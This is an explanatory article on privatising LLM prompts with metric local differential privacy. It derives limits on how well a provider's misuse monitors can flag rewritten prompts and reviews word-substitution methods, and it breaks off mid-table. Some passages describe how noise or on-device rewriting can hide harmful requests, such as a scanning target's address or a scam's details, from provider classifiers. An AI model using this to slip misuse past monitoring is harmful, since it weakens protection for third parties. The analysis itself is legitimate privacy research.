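# Rewriting prompts with metric local differential privacy, and whether providers can still detect misuse

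## What a provider sees in a prompt, and how privacy noise is measured

Prompt privacy is the protection of the text, or prompts, that people send to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Prompts often contain names, figures and other personal details alongside the request. Privacy software on the user's device can alter those details, or reword the whole prompt, before sending it to the company running the model. The company also checks prompts for fraud, cyberattacks and other prohibited uses, and rewriting may hide this misuse. Much of the research on rewriting uses differential privacy, a mathematical measure of how much a randomised output reveals about its input.

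### From the device to the provider

*Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2025) gives an ordinary example of a prompt, in which the user writes that Kaiser Soze is 50 and earns 500,000 a year, and asks for his ideal retirement plan.

On the device, the user and the application can read the whole prompt. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) defines the trusted environment as whatever the user trusts, which for a bank employee can include the bank's servers. Any rewriting has to happen inside that environment. The application then encrypts the prompt before sending it. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists TLS 1.2 or higher for this encryption, the protocol that also secures ordinary web browsing. Network operators can see that the device is contacting the provider and roughly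 how much data it sends, but they can't read the prompt.

The provider can still read a prompt sent over TLS, though, because it is one end of the connection. Its server uses the session key to decrypt the prompt and passes the plain text to the model. Encrypting stored copies protects against someone who steals a disk, but the service still has to read the prompt to answer it. Cryptographers have methods for computing on text that stays encrypted, but they are very slow. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues cite more than 16 minutes for a single run of BERT, a language model from 2018 that is tiny by current standards.

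Other companies may handle a prompt before it reaches the model. A firm that builds a financial-advice app on someone else's model usually assembles the request on its own servers, so it can read the prompt. Cloud companies also run models that others developed. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines and states that OpenAI does not get the prompts. AWS makes a similar commitment in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* about the prompts its cloud service retains. Here, "provider" means the company that runs the model and receives the prompt, whether or not it trained the model.

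### How providers look for misuse

Providers monitor prompts in roughly four layers, which differ in how much they depend on a prompt's wording, earlier prompts, and the sender's identity.

Classifiers check each exchange in real time. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes them as Claude models, prompted or specially trained to recognise particular kinds of violation, with several running at once during a conversation. When a classifier detects an apparent attempt to write malware, the system can steer the answer with added instructions or, in a narrow set of cases, block it. The classifiers need little besides the wording of the exchange, so they can work without the sender's name and even when the provider deletes the prompt straight after processing it.

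Offline analysis searches stored prompts and responses for misuse that no single message reveals. For example, each post in an automated influence operation may look like an ordinary request for a political comment. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes one technique that Anthropic uses, in which a model summarizes each interaction and a further pass checks the summaries for signs of misuse across the account. Microsoft considers how often harmful content appears in a customer's traffic and how severe it is. These methods require a record of past use, and providers need the wording of prompts and responses to build it. How long providers may keep prompts for this purpose became openly disputed in 2026.

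A determined operator can also spread a job over many accounts or use credentials stolen from a legitimate customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that catching this requires storing data long enough to correlate it across both time and accounts. Linking accounts therefore requires history and a stable identifier, but not a person's name. Anthropic invites developers who build on its models to pass along an ID for each end user, and asks them to hash it first, which turns it into a scrambled string that stays the same from one request to the next. Replacing "Kaiser Soze" in the prompt hides the man the prompt is about, but doesn't change this string or hide the account that sent the prompt. Random rewriting could still break a link based on matching text, because two accounts sending the same phishing template would no longer send the same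 words.

Human review comes last. At Microsoft, authorised employees can open prompts only after the monitoring system has flagged them or tied them to a potentially abusive pattern, and they fetch the text by request ID with a manager's approval. Reviewers need the wording, and often some history, to tell a security researcher from a thief. They normally never see a prompt that the automated layers haven't flagged. Some newer arrangements remove the provider's staff from this step. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which the company receives only a signal about the type of activity, and the customer reviews the text.

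### Local differential privacy

Differential privacy began as a protection for statistical databases. A trusted curator holds everyone's records and adds random noise to the published totals, so that readers cannot tell whether the data included any one person. This does not fit the case of a prompt, where the would-be curator is the very company from which the user wants to hide the details. Local differential privacy (LDP) moves the noise to the user's side. A randomised procedure M satisfies ε-LDP if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any set of outputs O,

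Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ O]

No input can therefore be more than e^ε times as likely as another to produce the output the provider receives. The number ε is the privacy budget. At ε = 0, every input is equally likely to produce that output, so the output carries no information about the input. A larger ε allows less noise and gives less privacy. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues, 2026) states the definition with an extra term δ on the right-hand side. This term is a small allowance for failure that some rewriting methods need.

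Randomised response is the simplest procedure that meets the definition. Survey researchers used it decades before anyone defined differential privacy, and *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) lists it among the field's basic techniques. Suppose a pollster asks Soze whether he earns more than 400,000. Soze flips a coin in private. If it lands heads, he tells the truth. If it lands tails, he flips again and answers "yes" on heads and "no" on tails. If his true answer is "yes", he says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. If his true answer is "no", he says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and the corresponding ratio for the answer "no" is also 3, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, about 1.1.

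If the pollster initially thought a respondent had a 10% chance of having a high salary (odds of 1 to 9), a "yes" triples the odds to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. No answer can shift the odds by more than a factor of 3, whatever else the pollster knows. With thousands of respondents, the pollster can still estimate the share p who earn that much, because the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2.

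A prompt has no such crowd to average over, and it has far more than two possible values. The obvious way to extend randomised response to a vocabulary of 10,000 words is to give the true word a weight of e^ε and every other word a weight of 1. At ε = ln 3, the true word comes out with probability 3/10,002, or about 0.03%, and otherwise the output is a random other word. To get the true word half the time, ε has to rise to about 9.2, where the permitted ratio is almost 10,000. The user therefore gets either gibberish or very weak protection, with little in between.

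### Bringing in distance

*Geo-Indistinguishability* (Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) describes the same difficulty with location data. A user in Paris wants a list of nearby restaurants without disclosing an exact position. If every possible location must produce nearly the same reports, the service can't distinguish a user in Paris from one in London, and the list is useless. But this user doesn't mind revealing the city and only wants to hide the street.

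Metric local differential privacy (metric LDP) builds that preference into the definition. It takes a distance d between inputs and requires that

Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ O]

Inputs close together must be hard to tell apart, and the requirement loosens as the distance between them grows. For Soze's age, a budget of ε = 0.1 per year caps the ratio at about 1.1 between 50 and 51, at 2.7 between 50 and 60, and at 20 between 50 and 80. The provider can tell that he is neither a student nor a recent pensioner much more easily than it can tell his exact age. The noise can now favour values near the true one, so the reported age stays accurate enough for retirement advice.

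In *Broadening the Scope of Differential Privacy Using Metrics* (2013), Chatzikokolakis, Andrés and colleagues set out the general theory. They were motivated partly by location privacy, since someone may be willing to reveal that they are in Paris rather than New York, but not that they are at the Moulin Rouge rather than in the office. They also applied the definition to databases and household electricity meters, and credited earlier work that had used metrics to prove that programs were private. The *Geo-Indistinguishability* paper then worked out the location case in detail and gave a practical way to sample the noise on a map.

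The user gives up protection for coarse facts. Suppose the user in Paris chooses ε so that two places a kilometre apart have a ratio of at most 3. For places ten kilometres apart, the ratio can then be as high as 3 to the power of 10, or 59,049, which gives almost no protection. With text, the coarse fact is usually the topic. Rewriting software measures the distance between words using embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns so that words with related uses get similar lists. The software therefore tends to replace a word with a related one. Ganesh and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about a medication. The noise may swap in a similar drug, which still points to the illness.

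Closeness between embeddings only approximates closeness in meaning, so two prompts can have similar embeddings but differ in the detail the user cares about. The scale of embedding distances is also arbitrary, unlike kilometres or years. Doubling every number in the embeddings doubles every distance, which doubles the exponent in the privacy bound for the same ε.

Under both forms of the guarantee, privacy budgets add up over several releases, a rule called composition. *Spend Your Budget Wisely* (Meisenbacher, Lee and Matthes, 2025) gives the example of ten words, each rewritten at ε, which together carry a total of 10ε. Budgets also add up across successive prompts from one person, so if the budget per prompt is fixed, a daily user's guarantee weakens over time.

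Under the post-processing property, a private output keeps its guarantee through any further computation that does not use the original data. Gaboardi's *Differential Privacy* states that if M is ε-differentially private, so is f∘M for a function f. A misuse classifier is one such function, so the guarantee limits what its output can reveal about the original prompt.

### Four ways to rewrite a prompt

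Redaction deletes the sensitive parts of a prompt and leaves the rest exactly as the user wrote it. Soze's prompt becomes a question about a [blank] who is [blank] years old and earns [blank], which doesn't give a provider enough information to plan a retirement.

Pseudonymisation replaces names and identifiers with substitutes, and anyone who holds the key can reverse the substitution. The provider sees a different name, and the device restores "Kaiser Soze" in the answer. The key can be a lookup table on the device or a cryptographic key for format-preserving encryption (FPE), which turns a 16-digit card number into another 16-digit number so that the prompt still looks normal. Pseudonymisation works well when the model needs only the form of the item, but it works badly for a salary because the advice depends on the amount. The Prεεmpt system therefore encrypts names but adds metric-LDP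 noise to figures such as salaries.

Randomised words come from software that replaces each word with one drawn at random, usually weighted towards words with nearby embeddings. In an example from *NERaseText*, by Melo, Miranda and colleagues, "My name is Mateo and I work at Google in NYC" becomes "Hi I am David and I help at Apple in Mexico". No key can undo this, because the device chose the new words at random instead of encrypting the original ones. *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* (2026) criticises the approach for treating almost every word as sensitive, which damages harmless words as well as revealing ones.

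To randomise whole sentences, a language model takes the whole text as input and writes a new version, with noise added either to its internal representation of the text or to its choice of each next word. The result is usually more coherent than words drawn separately. The original phrasing may disappear entirely, and with enough noise the meaning is lost too.

Only randomised methods can have an ε. Redaction and pseudonymisation change the listed items but offer no differential-privacy guarantee about what the remaining text implies. People nevertheless seem to prefer them in practice. Ganesh and colleagues examined 11 publicly available prompt-privacy tools and found that none used differential privacy, although a significant portion of the research literature is about it. The tools ran a model locally, stripped or masked sensitive items, or relied on specially secured hardware.

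### ε per character, word, token or document

A privacy budget means little without the unit of text it covers, because methods that apply it to a whole prompt, each word or each character could all be described as "ε = 1". Soze's original prompt has 17 words and 90 characters. At ε = 1 for the whole prompt, the provider's odds between any two possible prompts shift by a factor of at most 2.7. At ε = 1 per word, composition gives a total of 17, which raises that limit to about 24 million. At ε = 1 per character, the total is 90 and the limit is a 40-digit number.

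Published methods vary in the same way. *With Privacy, Size Matters* (2025) and *Just Rewrite It Again* (2024) both test DP-Prompt, which paraphrases a text with a language model and randomises the choice of each token (a word or piece of a word). The 2025 paper also uses 1-Diffractor, a word-replacement method under metric LDP, and the 2024 paper also uses DP-BART, which adds noise to a model's representation of a whole document.

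| Method | Unit | Values of ε | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Diffractor | word, scaled by distance | 0.5, 1, 3 | *With Privacy, Size Matters* |
| DP-Prompt, rescaled scores | token | 1.14, 1.33, 1.6 | *With Privacy, Size Matters* |
| DP-Prompt | generated word | 137, 206 | *Just Rewrite It Again* |
| DP-BART | document | 625, 1875 | *Just Rewrite It Again* |

The ε values in the two DP-Prompt rows differ by a factor of about a hundred because they are based on different score ranges. The method's ε per token is twice the range of scores that the model can give to candidate tokens, divided by the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of token more random as it increases. Scores from −95 to 8 span 103, so a temperature of 1.5 gives 2 × 103 / 1.5 = 137. *With Privacy, Size Matters* first rescales the scores to between 0 and 1, so the same temperature gives 2 × 1 / 1.5 = 1.33. The rescaling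 also changes how the model chooses tokens. No candidate can then be even twice as likely as any other, so the model chooses almost at random.

A large total ε does not always mean that the rewritten text is readable. Melo and colleagues added up the budget of SanText, another word-replacement method, at ε = 1 per word, and got totals of 53 on a set of film-review sentences and 431 on a set of question-answering texts. A total of 53 gives almost no formal guarantee, yet a model trained on the rewritten reviews judged their sentiment correctly only 49.66% of the time, about as well as a coin toss, against 92.43% with the original text. Igamberdiev and Habernal's *DP-BART for Privatized Text Rewriting under Local Differential Privacy* (2023) gives a similar example, in which a remark about a game's performance became a sentence about "kitty racing" at a document-level ε of 750. The formula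 bounds the worst case, and that bound can be far above what an attacker could actually extract.

For that reason, Li and colleagues measured leakage directly. They gave a simulated attacker a rewritten text and a list of candidate originals, and recorded how often it picked the right one. Across six rewriting methods, the attacker's success rate varied widely at similar values of ε. In their sample outputs, DP-Prompt at a nominal ε of 1000 returned a short comment nearly word for word, including the writer's plea not to share a name or e-mail address. ADePT, which adds noise to a representation of the whole sentence, instead returned a string of unrelated words that starts "sues run barcelona".

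## What a privacy guarantee implies for any misuse detector

A provider's misuse monitor reads the same rewritten text that an attacker would, so differential privacy limits what either can infer about the original prompt. If an attacker can't reliably tell two original prompts apart, a monitor can't reliably tell which of the two to flag.

### From the definition to a limit on detection

Suppose the software M on the user's device satisfies ε-LDP for whole prompts, and the monitor decides from the rewritten prompt alone. The monitor in effect divides all possible rewritten prompts into those it flags and those it lets through. Call the flagged set F. An original prompt x then has probability Pr[M(x) ∈ F] of triggering a flag, where the randomness comes from the rewriting. The definition of LDP applies to any set of outputs, including F, so for a harmful prompt x and a harmless prompt x′,

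Pr[M(x) ∈ F] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ F]

This is true for every such pair, so it is also true on average. The average over harmful prompts is the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of harmful prompts that the monitor flags. The average over harmless prompts is the false-positive rate (FPR). Hence

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR

The prompts that the monitor lets through are a set of outputs too. Applying the definition to them, with the harmless prompt on the left this time, gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR), which rearranges to

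TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − FPR)

Both limits apply to the monitor, so only the lower one matters. Neither depends on how the monitor works, whether F comes from a keyword list, a team of analysts or a future model.

A provider with millions of users can't afford to flag many innocent prompts, so take an FPR of 1%.

| ε for the whole prompt | e^ε · FPR | 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − FPR) | Highest possible TPR |
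|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 10.4% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 63.6% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20% | 95.1% | 20% |
| 5 | 148% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

Flagging 1% of all prompts at random would catch 1% of the harmful ones, and at ε = 1 even the best possible monitor does only slightly better. To catch 90% of harmful prompts at ε = 1, it would have to flag at least 73% of the harmless ones. The maximum share of harmful prompts a monitor can catch while flagging 1% of harmless ones rises steeply with ε, reaching 99% at ε = 4.6.

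With some procedures, a monitor can reach the limit exactly. In the salary survey described earlier, where e^ε was 3, a monitor looking for high earners could flag every "yes", for a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 25%. To bring the FPR down to 1%, it could flag one "yes" in 25 at random. Its TPR would then be 3%, which is e^ε times the FPR.

Statisticians know these inequalities as limits on hypothesis tests. In *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) prove that these limits are equivalent to differential privacy, and credit Wasserman and Zhou with an earlier result in one direction. Their version tests whether one person's record is in a database, and it includes the failure allowance δ, which raises the first limit to e^ε · FPR + δ. The equivalence means that rewriting that is private at ε = 1 can't leave enough of a trace for any misuse monitor to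 beat the limit.

### Ceilings, not predictions

These figures are the most that a monitor could achieve, and real detection can fall far below them. In *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators*, Fatima, Limnios and colleagues (2026) run a privacy program thousands of times on two social networks that differ in a single connection. They train detectors to tell the outputs apart, then use the same inequalities to calculate the smallest ε consistent with the detectors' success. On the network of a 34-member karate club, at a nominal ε of 5, randomised response leaked nearly as much as the guarantee allowed, with an average measured ε of 4.6. PrivGraph, which rebuilds the network from noisy summaries of its communities, had the same nominal ε but a measured average of 0.25. That corresponds to a TPR about 1.3 times the FPR, while the guarantee allowed 148 times. They note that a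 stronger detector might find more leakage.

The gap between the theoretical ceiling and actual detection can be even larger with text. In the matching test by Li and colleagues, a language model learned almost nothing from the output of ADePT or DP-BART, even at a nominal ε of 1000 or more, where the ceiling is practically 100%. Attacks on the noisy internal representations, before they were decoded into text, almost always succeeded at the largest privacy budgets. Decoding had destroyed the signal, and a provider receives only the decoded text.

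A small ε may not prevent detection if the guarantee doesn't cover every pair of prompts. CusText+ replaces each word with one from a short list, 20 words by default. Two words with different lists can produce different outputs, so no finite ε limits how easily a monitor can tell them apart. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *InferDPT*, found that an attacker could recover 40% of the original words from CusText+ at ε = 0.01. LDP over whole prompts with the same ε would make detection practically impossible.

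The limits also apply only to evidence from the rewritten text. A provider may have other evidence, such as knowing that an account is new or that its payment card was stolen. At ε = 1, a flag based on the rewritten text can multiply the odds of misuse by at most 2.7. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, the flag raises the chance of misuse to at most about one in 3,700, which is still too low to be useful. If the account's behaviour has already put the chance at one in ten, the same flag can raise it to as much as 23%. Andrés and colleagues make a similar point about location: someone who already knows that a user is at an airport needs only the approximate city to work out which airport it is.

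### Why ambiguous requests disappear first

Metric LDP replaces the single factor e^ε with one that grows with distance. The same argument as before gives

Pr[flag x] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[flag x′]

If ε = 1 and the monitor flags a harmless prompt 1% of the time, it can flag a harmful prompt at distance 2 from the harmless one at most e² ≈ 7.4 times as often, or 7.4% of the time. At distance 20 the factor is about 485 million, so the guarantee puts no useful limit on detection.

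Suppose the software randomises each word separately, so that the distance between two prompts is the sum of the distances between their corresponding words. "How do I get into my account?" and "How do I get into her account?" differ in one word. If the distance between "my" and "her" is 2, the 7.4% limit applies. A prompt that openly asks for software to steal passwords might differ from any ordinary request in ten words, each at a distance of 2, for a total of 20. As the user lowers the budget, the monitor therefore loses the ability to detect ambiguous, dual-use requests first, and overt ones later. At ε = 0.1, the 7.4% limit applies even to the prompt at distance 20.

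A monitor could still catch many ambiguous requests while keeping its overall FPR below 1%, because the limit under metric LDP applies to neighbouring prompts, not whole populations. Suppose harmless questions about computer security make up 0.5% of traffic. The monitor could flag every prompt that looks like a security question and add only half a percentage point to its FPR, but it would then flag all the security researchers. With ε = 1 and a distance of 2, catching 90% of the harmful prompts means flagging their harmless neighbours at least 26% of the time. The monitor couldn't do this under ordinary LDP, where every harmless prompt is subject to the same limit.

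The privacy guarantee puts no meaningful limit on detecting overt requests, but it doesn't ensure that a detector will catch them. *Optimal Geo-Indistinguishable Mechanisms for Location Privacy* (2014) says the adversary is "allowed" to distinguish distant secrets, but the definition doesn't guarantee that it can. Metric LDP helps misuse detection only to the extent that harmful prompts are far from harmless ones in the chosen metric. With embeddings, a request to test a lock and a request to defeat one may be close together. When two people send identical words with different intentions, the distance is zero, and no monitor can tell the intentions apart using the text, with or without rewriting.

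### What a linked history adds

Cross-session monitoring gives the provider more than one rewritten prompt to analyze. If an account sends 50 prompts, each with a fresh ε of 0.1, any one prompt allows a TPR of at most 1.1% at a 1% FPR. By composition, the 50 together have a privacy budget of ε = 5, which raises the limit to 99.3% at the same FPR. Linking the requests therefore seems to make detection almost certain, when it was barely better than chance for a single prompt.

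The sum is a valid bound, but it greatly overstates what 50 prompts reveal. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, give an exact formula that builds on the work of Kairouz and colleagues. Under this formula, the best possible monitor's task is equivalent to working out which of two biased coins is being tossed. At ε = 0.1, the "harmful" coin lands heads 52.5% of the time and the "harmless" one 47.5%. Fifty heads in a row would be e^5, or about 148, times as likely with the harmful coin, which is the ratio given by the summed budget. But even the harmful coin produces such a run only about once in a hundred trillion attempts. With more typical results, 50 tosses provide little evidence of which coin it is.

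| Linked prompts at ε = 0.1 each | Summed ε | Highest TPR according to the sum | Highest TPR according to the exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 5 | 99.3% | about 5% |
| 500 | 50 | practically 100% | about 46% |
| 1,000 | 100 | practically 100% | about 80% |
| 2,300 | 230 | practically 100% | about 99.3% |

A history of prompts restores the power to detect misuse, but slowly when each prompt carries strong noise. The table's figures apply only when every prompt in the harmful history differs from its harmless counterpart. If an operator hides three harmful prompts among 47 ordinary ones, only those three provide any information, and the limit is 1.35%.

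The user loses privacy whenever the monitor gains detecting power. The two coins could equally represent a user who has a certain illness and one who doesn't, if the illness affects what they write in every prompt. A provider that links 2,300 prompts could then identify the illness with the same 99.3% and 1% rates. Andrés and colleagues illustrate this loss with the extreme case of a user who reports the same location twice. Each report has its own noise, so the two together reveal the location more precisely than either alone. The Prεεmpt system sets its privacy budget separately for each session, and Roy Chowdhury and colleagues note that the model can keep a history of the sanitised prompts. This arrangement does not limit the total privacy loss over a year.

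Pooling prompts from many people could reveal a campaign without increasing any one person's privacy budget. If 2,300 accounts each send one noisy prompt from the same phishing campaign, and the provider has grouped them by some other clue, such as a shared payment method, it could detect the campaign as a whole. Each person's budget would still be 0.1, as in the salary survey. The provider would learn that the group is suspicious, but couldn't pick out an innocent account that had ended up in it.

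The provider doesn't necessarily need to keep the text for this. In the coin example, a running count of heads for each account is enough to test for one pattern. But analysts who think of a new pattern later can look for it in past traffic only if someone has kept the rewritten prompts.

### If the model can read the request, can a monitor?

A rewritten prompt is useful only if the model can still answer it, which suggests that the provider's classifier could interpret it too. The provider also sees the model's response, which might contain working malware no matter how scrambled the prompt was.

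Under LDP over whole prompts, a budget small enough to make every monitor ineffective also stops the model from giving malicious users help that it doesn't give everyone else. For example, a monitor could flag any response that contains a phishing kit. If harmful prompts get a phishing kit half of the time, then at ε = 1 harmless prompts must get one at least 18% of the time, and nobody would use such a service. If harmful prompts get one 80% of the time and harmless prompts only 1% of the time, ε must be at least ln 80, or about 4.4, and a provider that can recognise a phishing kit can catch 80% of the harmful prompts.

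The model's response is post-processing of the rewritten prompt, so it can't contain more information about the original prompt than the rewritten one does. In practice, the response may still be easier to check for misuse, since the model has already interpreted the garbled text.

*No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general trade-off. A weighted sum of the privacy leaked and the usefulness lost can't fall below a positive, problem-dependent constant. A very useful rewritten prompt must therefore leak something. But the paper measures leakage by how well the provider can infer the original prompt, and a provider could infer a lot of it without learning what made the request harmful.

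The argument from usefulness also assumes that the monitor can interpret rewritten prompts as well as the model can. When Li and colleagues tested the rewritten prompt "moving from india to salt washing", a language model correctly matched it to a request for flights from Indianapolis to Seattle, while a comparison of embeddings chose the wrong original. On another prompt, only the embedding comparison was correct. Even a small gap in ability could let a request through if the main model understands it and a cheaper classifier doesn't. The provider could have the main model check each prompt as well, but that would require extra computation.

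A better monitor doesn't help when the harm depends on a detail that the model doesn't need. Prεεmpt encrypts names, account numbers and IP addresses, which identify machines on the internet. If a user asks for a script that looks for weaknesses in the machine at a certain address, the provider sees a different, valid-looking address and can't tell whether the real one belongs to the user or to a hospital. The model can still write the script, and the user's device then puts the real address back. Similarly, the provider can read a request for a threatening letter or a forged reference but can't see who the victim is. It can still detect misuse that is obvious from the request itself.

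The user's device can also write the final text, in which case the provider never sees it. InferDPT, a system designed by Tong and colleagues, sends the instruction to the provider unchanged but randomises the document that comes with it. The remote model continues the randomised document, and a small model on the device uses the result to write a continuation of the real one. In their example, the original is about a man who has waited 19 years for a visa. The remote model writes about a woman hoping for a new life in the US, and the local model turns this into a passage about the man.

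At ε = 3, with a local model of 3.89 gigabytes, Tong and colleagues found the quality comparable to GPT-4's on three metrics. But their task was open-ended writing, where a passage about the wrong person is still useful material. Repairing an exploit written for the wrong program would be much harder for a small model, and a user whose local model could do that might not need the remote one. The method seems more useful for persuasive or deceptive writing, where the remote model supplies the style and the device adds the false details. The unchanged instruction would still reveal a user who openly asked for a scam.

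SnD, a method by Mai and colleagues, leaves the provider with even less to read. *Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference* (2026) describes how the device sends noisy embeddings instead of words, and the remote model returns noisy embeddings. A separate model then removes the noise, using the original input and the exact noise that the device added. Ordinary chatbot services don't accept embeddings, so the provider would have to agree to do so. If it did, its response would also be a list of noisy numbers, and a monitor that looks for harmful text would have no text to check.

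## Replacing words one at a time

The simplest way to apply metric LDP to a prompt is to randomise each word separately. Much of the software that does this builds on an algorithm from Amazon, which Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues (2019) set out in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations*. In their setting, a company collects one word from each of many users, for instance in a survey, and wants to give the words to an analyst without exposing anyone's exact choice. The algorithm also handles longer texts word by word, and later researchers used it on prompts.

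### From a word to a point and back

For each word w, the user's device takes three steps:

1. It looks up the word's embedding φ(w), which is a point in a space of n dimensions. GloVe, a public set of embeddings for 400,000 words, comes in versions with 50 to 300 dimensions.
2. It adds a random vector z, drawn with a probability density proportional to e^(−ε‖z‖), where ‖z‖ is the length of z.
3. It outputs the word whose embedding is nearest to φ(w) + z.

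If the device had started from another word w′ instead of w, the distance from the starting word to any given landing point would differ by at most d(w, w′), the distance between the two words. The probability density at that point would therefore differ by a factor of at most e^(ε·d(w, w′)), as metric LDP requires. The search in step 3 is post-processing, so the privacy guarantee also holds for the output word.

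With hundreds of dimensions, few noise vectors are short, even though the density in step 2 is highest at zero. This is because the volume at a distance r from the starting point grows as r^(n−1). The length of z has a mean of n/ε and a standard deviation of √n/ε. With 300 dimensions and ε = 35, the mean is 8.6, and about 95% of draws fall between 7.6 and 9.6. At the same ε, the mean is 1.4 with 50 dimensions and 29 with 1,024. A value of ε chosen for one set of embeddings is therefore a poor guide for another.

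### One sentence at two budgets

In *Preempting Text Sanitization Utility in Resource-Constrained Privacy-Preserving LLM Interactions*, Carpentier, Asghar and colleagues (2024) applied a slightly modified version of the algorithm to a sample text that begins "Emily Carter, born on April 12, 1990, resides at 482 Maple Street". They used the 1,024-dimensional embeddings of BART, a language model that splits text into tokens.

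At ε = 100, where the mean noise length is about 10, this became "Rachel guiName,Born inApril 13, 1990", followed by the correct street address. The social security number in the text, 123-45-6789, became 127.456789. The provider could still follow the passage, but it would also have Emily's address and all but one digit of her number. At ε = 35, the output was fragments such as "mouths Dubai excessively", with none of the original meaning left.

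### Why close substitutes rarely appear

Word-level metric LDP is supposed to fall between these extremes by replacing most words with related ones. Feyisetan and colleagues reported such replacements for "hockey", including "broomball" and "futsal" with strong noise, and "goaltender" and "nhl" with weaker noise.

Carpentier and colleagues could not reproduce this when they followed the published algorithm exactly. Using 300-dimensional GloVe embeddings at ε = 19, they ran "hockey" through it 1,000 times and got "hockey" back 996 times. They then replaced the exact search in step 3 with an approximate one, which is faster but sometimes misses the nearest word. This version returned "hockey" 593 times, with "nhl" and "soccer" among the substitutes, much as in the original paper. Across about 320,000 words, the exact search returned the original word more than 99% of the time at ε = 25 and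 above. The approximate search returned it about 11% of the time at ε = 25 and 40% at ε = 50.

Amazon's published code uses an approximate search, so Carpentier and colleagues suspect that the original experiments did too. If so, much of the apparent privacy came from search errors that ε does not control. Feyisetan and colleagues had reported that an attack on rewritten search queries did no better than guessing at ε = 23, which is hard to explain if nearly every query was left unchanged.

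The formal guarantee still holds with either search, but it is extremely weak at these budgets. In 300-dimensional GloVe, the average distance from a word to its nearest neighbour is about 5.8, so at ε = 35 the permitted ratio between the two words is e^203, or about 10^88. Lowering that ratio to 20 would require an ε of about 0.5. The mean noise length would then be about 580, a hundred times the distance to the nearest word, and the output would be practically random.

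The same four researchers explained the missing middle ground in a follow-up, *dχ-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality* (Asghar, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). They compared words to American states. Noise that moves a resident of Kansas a few hundred miles may well leave them nearest to a different state, but the same noise moves a resident of Hawaii into the Pacific, where the nearest state is still Hawaii. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, almost every word is isolated in this way.

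At ε = 35, noise of length 8.6 does not replace a word whose neighbour is only 5.8 away, because the noise points in a random direction. In 300 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the line joining any two words, so the noise typically moves the point only about 0.5 towards or away from a given neighbour. To change the output to that neighbour, the noise would have to move the point more than 2.9 towards it, which is half the distance between the two words.

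At ε = 10, the typical movement rises to 1.7, and the point ends up closer to the nearest neighbour than to the original in about one run in 20. But at that noise level, hundreds of thousands of more distant words can also be chosen. Each is unlikely, but together they are much more likely than the few good substitutes. As the user lowers ε, the output therefore switches from the original word to unrelated words, with very few close substitutes in between.

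Asghar and colleagues propose an extra step after the device finds the word nearest to the noisy point. The device ranks that word's neighbours, counting the word itself as rank 0, and picks one with probability proportional to e^(−cε·rank). For 300-dimensional GloVe they set c to 0.04. At ε = 15, the device then keeps the word it found 45% of the time and takes its closest neighbour 25% of the time. This step does not use the original word, so it is post-processing and the privacy guarantee still holds. The drawback is that c must be tuned by trial and error for each set of embeddings.

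Carpentier and colleagues adopted the extra step in their system, but the formula they print has no c. At ε = 35, the formula as printed would pick a different word only about once in 10^15 attempts.

### Choosing from a list instead of adding noise

*TEM* (Carvalho, Vasiloudis and Feyisetan, 2021) had already dropped the noisy vector. In its method, the truncated exponential mechanism, the device lists the words within a distance γ of the original and adds a single placeholder for all the words outside that radius. It then draws from this list, giving each word a probability proportional to e^(−εd/2), where d is the word's distance from the original. If it draws the placeholder, the device outputs one of the outside words at random.

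TEM adapts to how crowded the vocabulary is around each word. In a test on film reviews at ε = 2, a model trained on TEM's output judged sentiment correctly 75% of the time. A model trained on the earlier algorithm's output was correct 52% of the time, about the same as random guessing.

Asghar and colleagues nevertheless expect TEM to show the same all-or-nothing behaviour, because it also chooses by distance. The formula for γ supports this. With a vocabulary of 400,000 words and the error allowance of 0.1% that Carvalho and colleagues used, γ is about 20 at ε = 2 but only about 4 at ε = 10. At ε = 10, a word whose nearest neighbour is 5.8 away is therefore alone inside its radius, and TEM returns it unchanged 99.9% of the time. *A Comparative Analysis of Word-Level Metric Differential Privacy* (2024) reports an abrupt change in one set of tests on film reviews, where the share of words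 that TEM left unchanged jumped from 0.1% to 99.2% between one noise setting and the next.

*1-Diffractor* (Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes, 2024) avoids the empty space by arranging the vocabulary in a line. The line starts with a random word, followed by the word nearest to it, then the unused word nearest to that one, and so on until every word is placed. To rewrite a word, the device moves a random number of places along the line, and the probability of moving k places is proportional to e^(−ε|k|). Every place holds a word, so the device never has to search for the nearest one.

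A word stays where it is with probability (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). For a harmless six-word prompt such as "When does the hockey season start?", this gives:

| ε per word | Chance that a given word stays the same | Average number of words unchanged | Chance that the whole prompt stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
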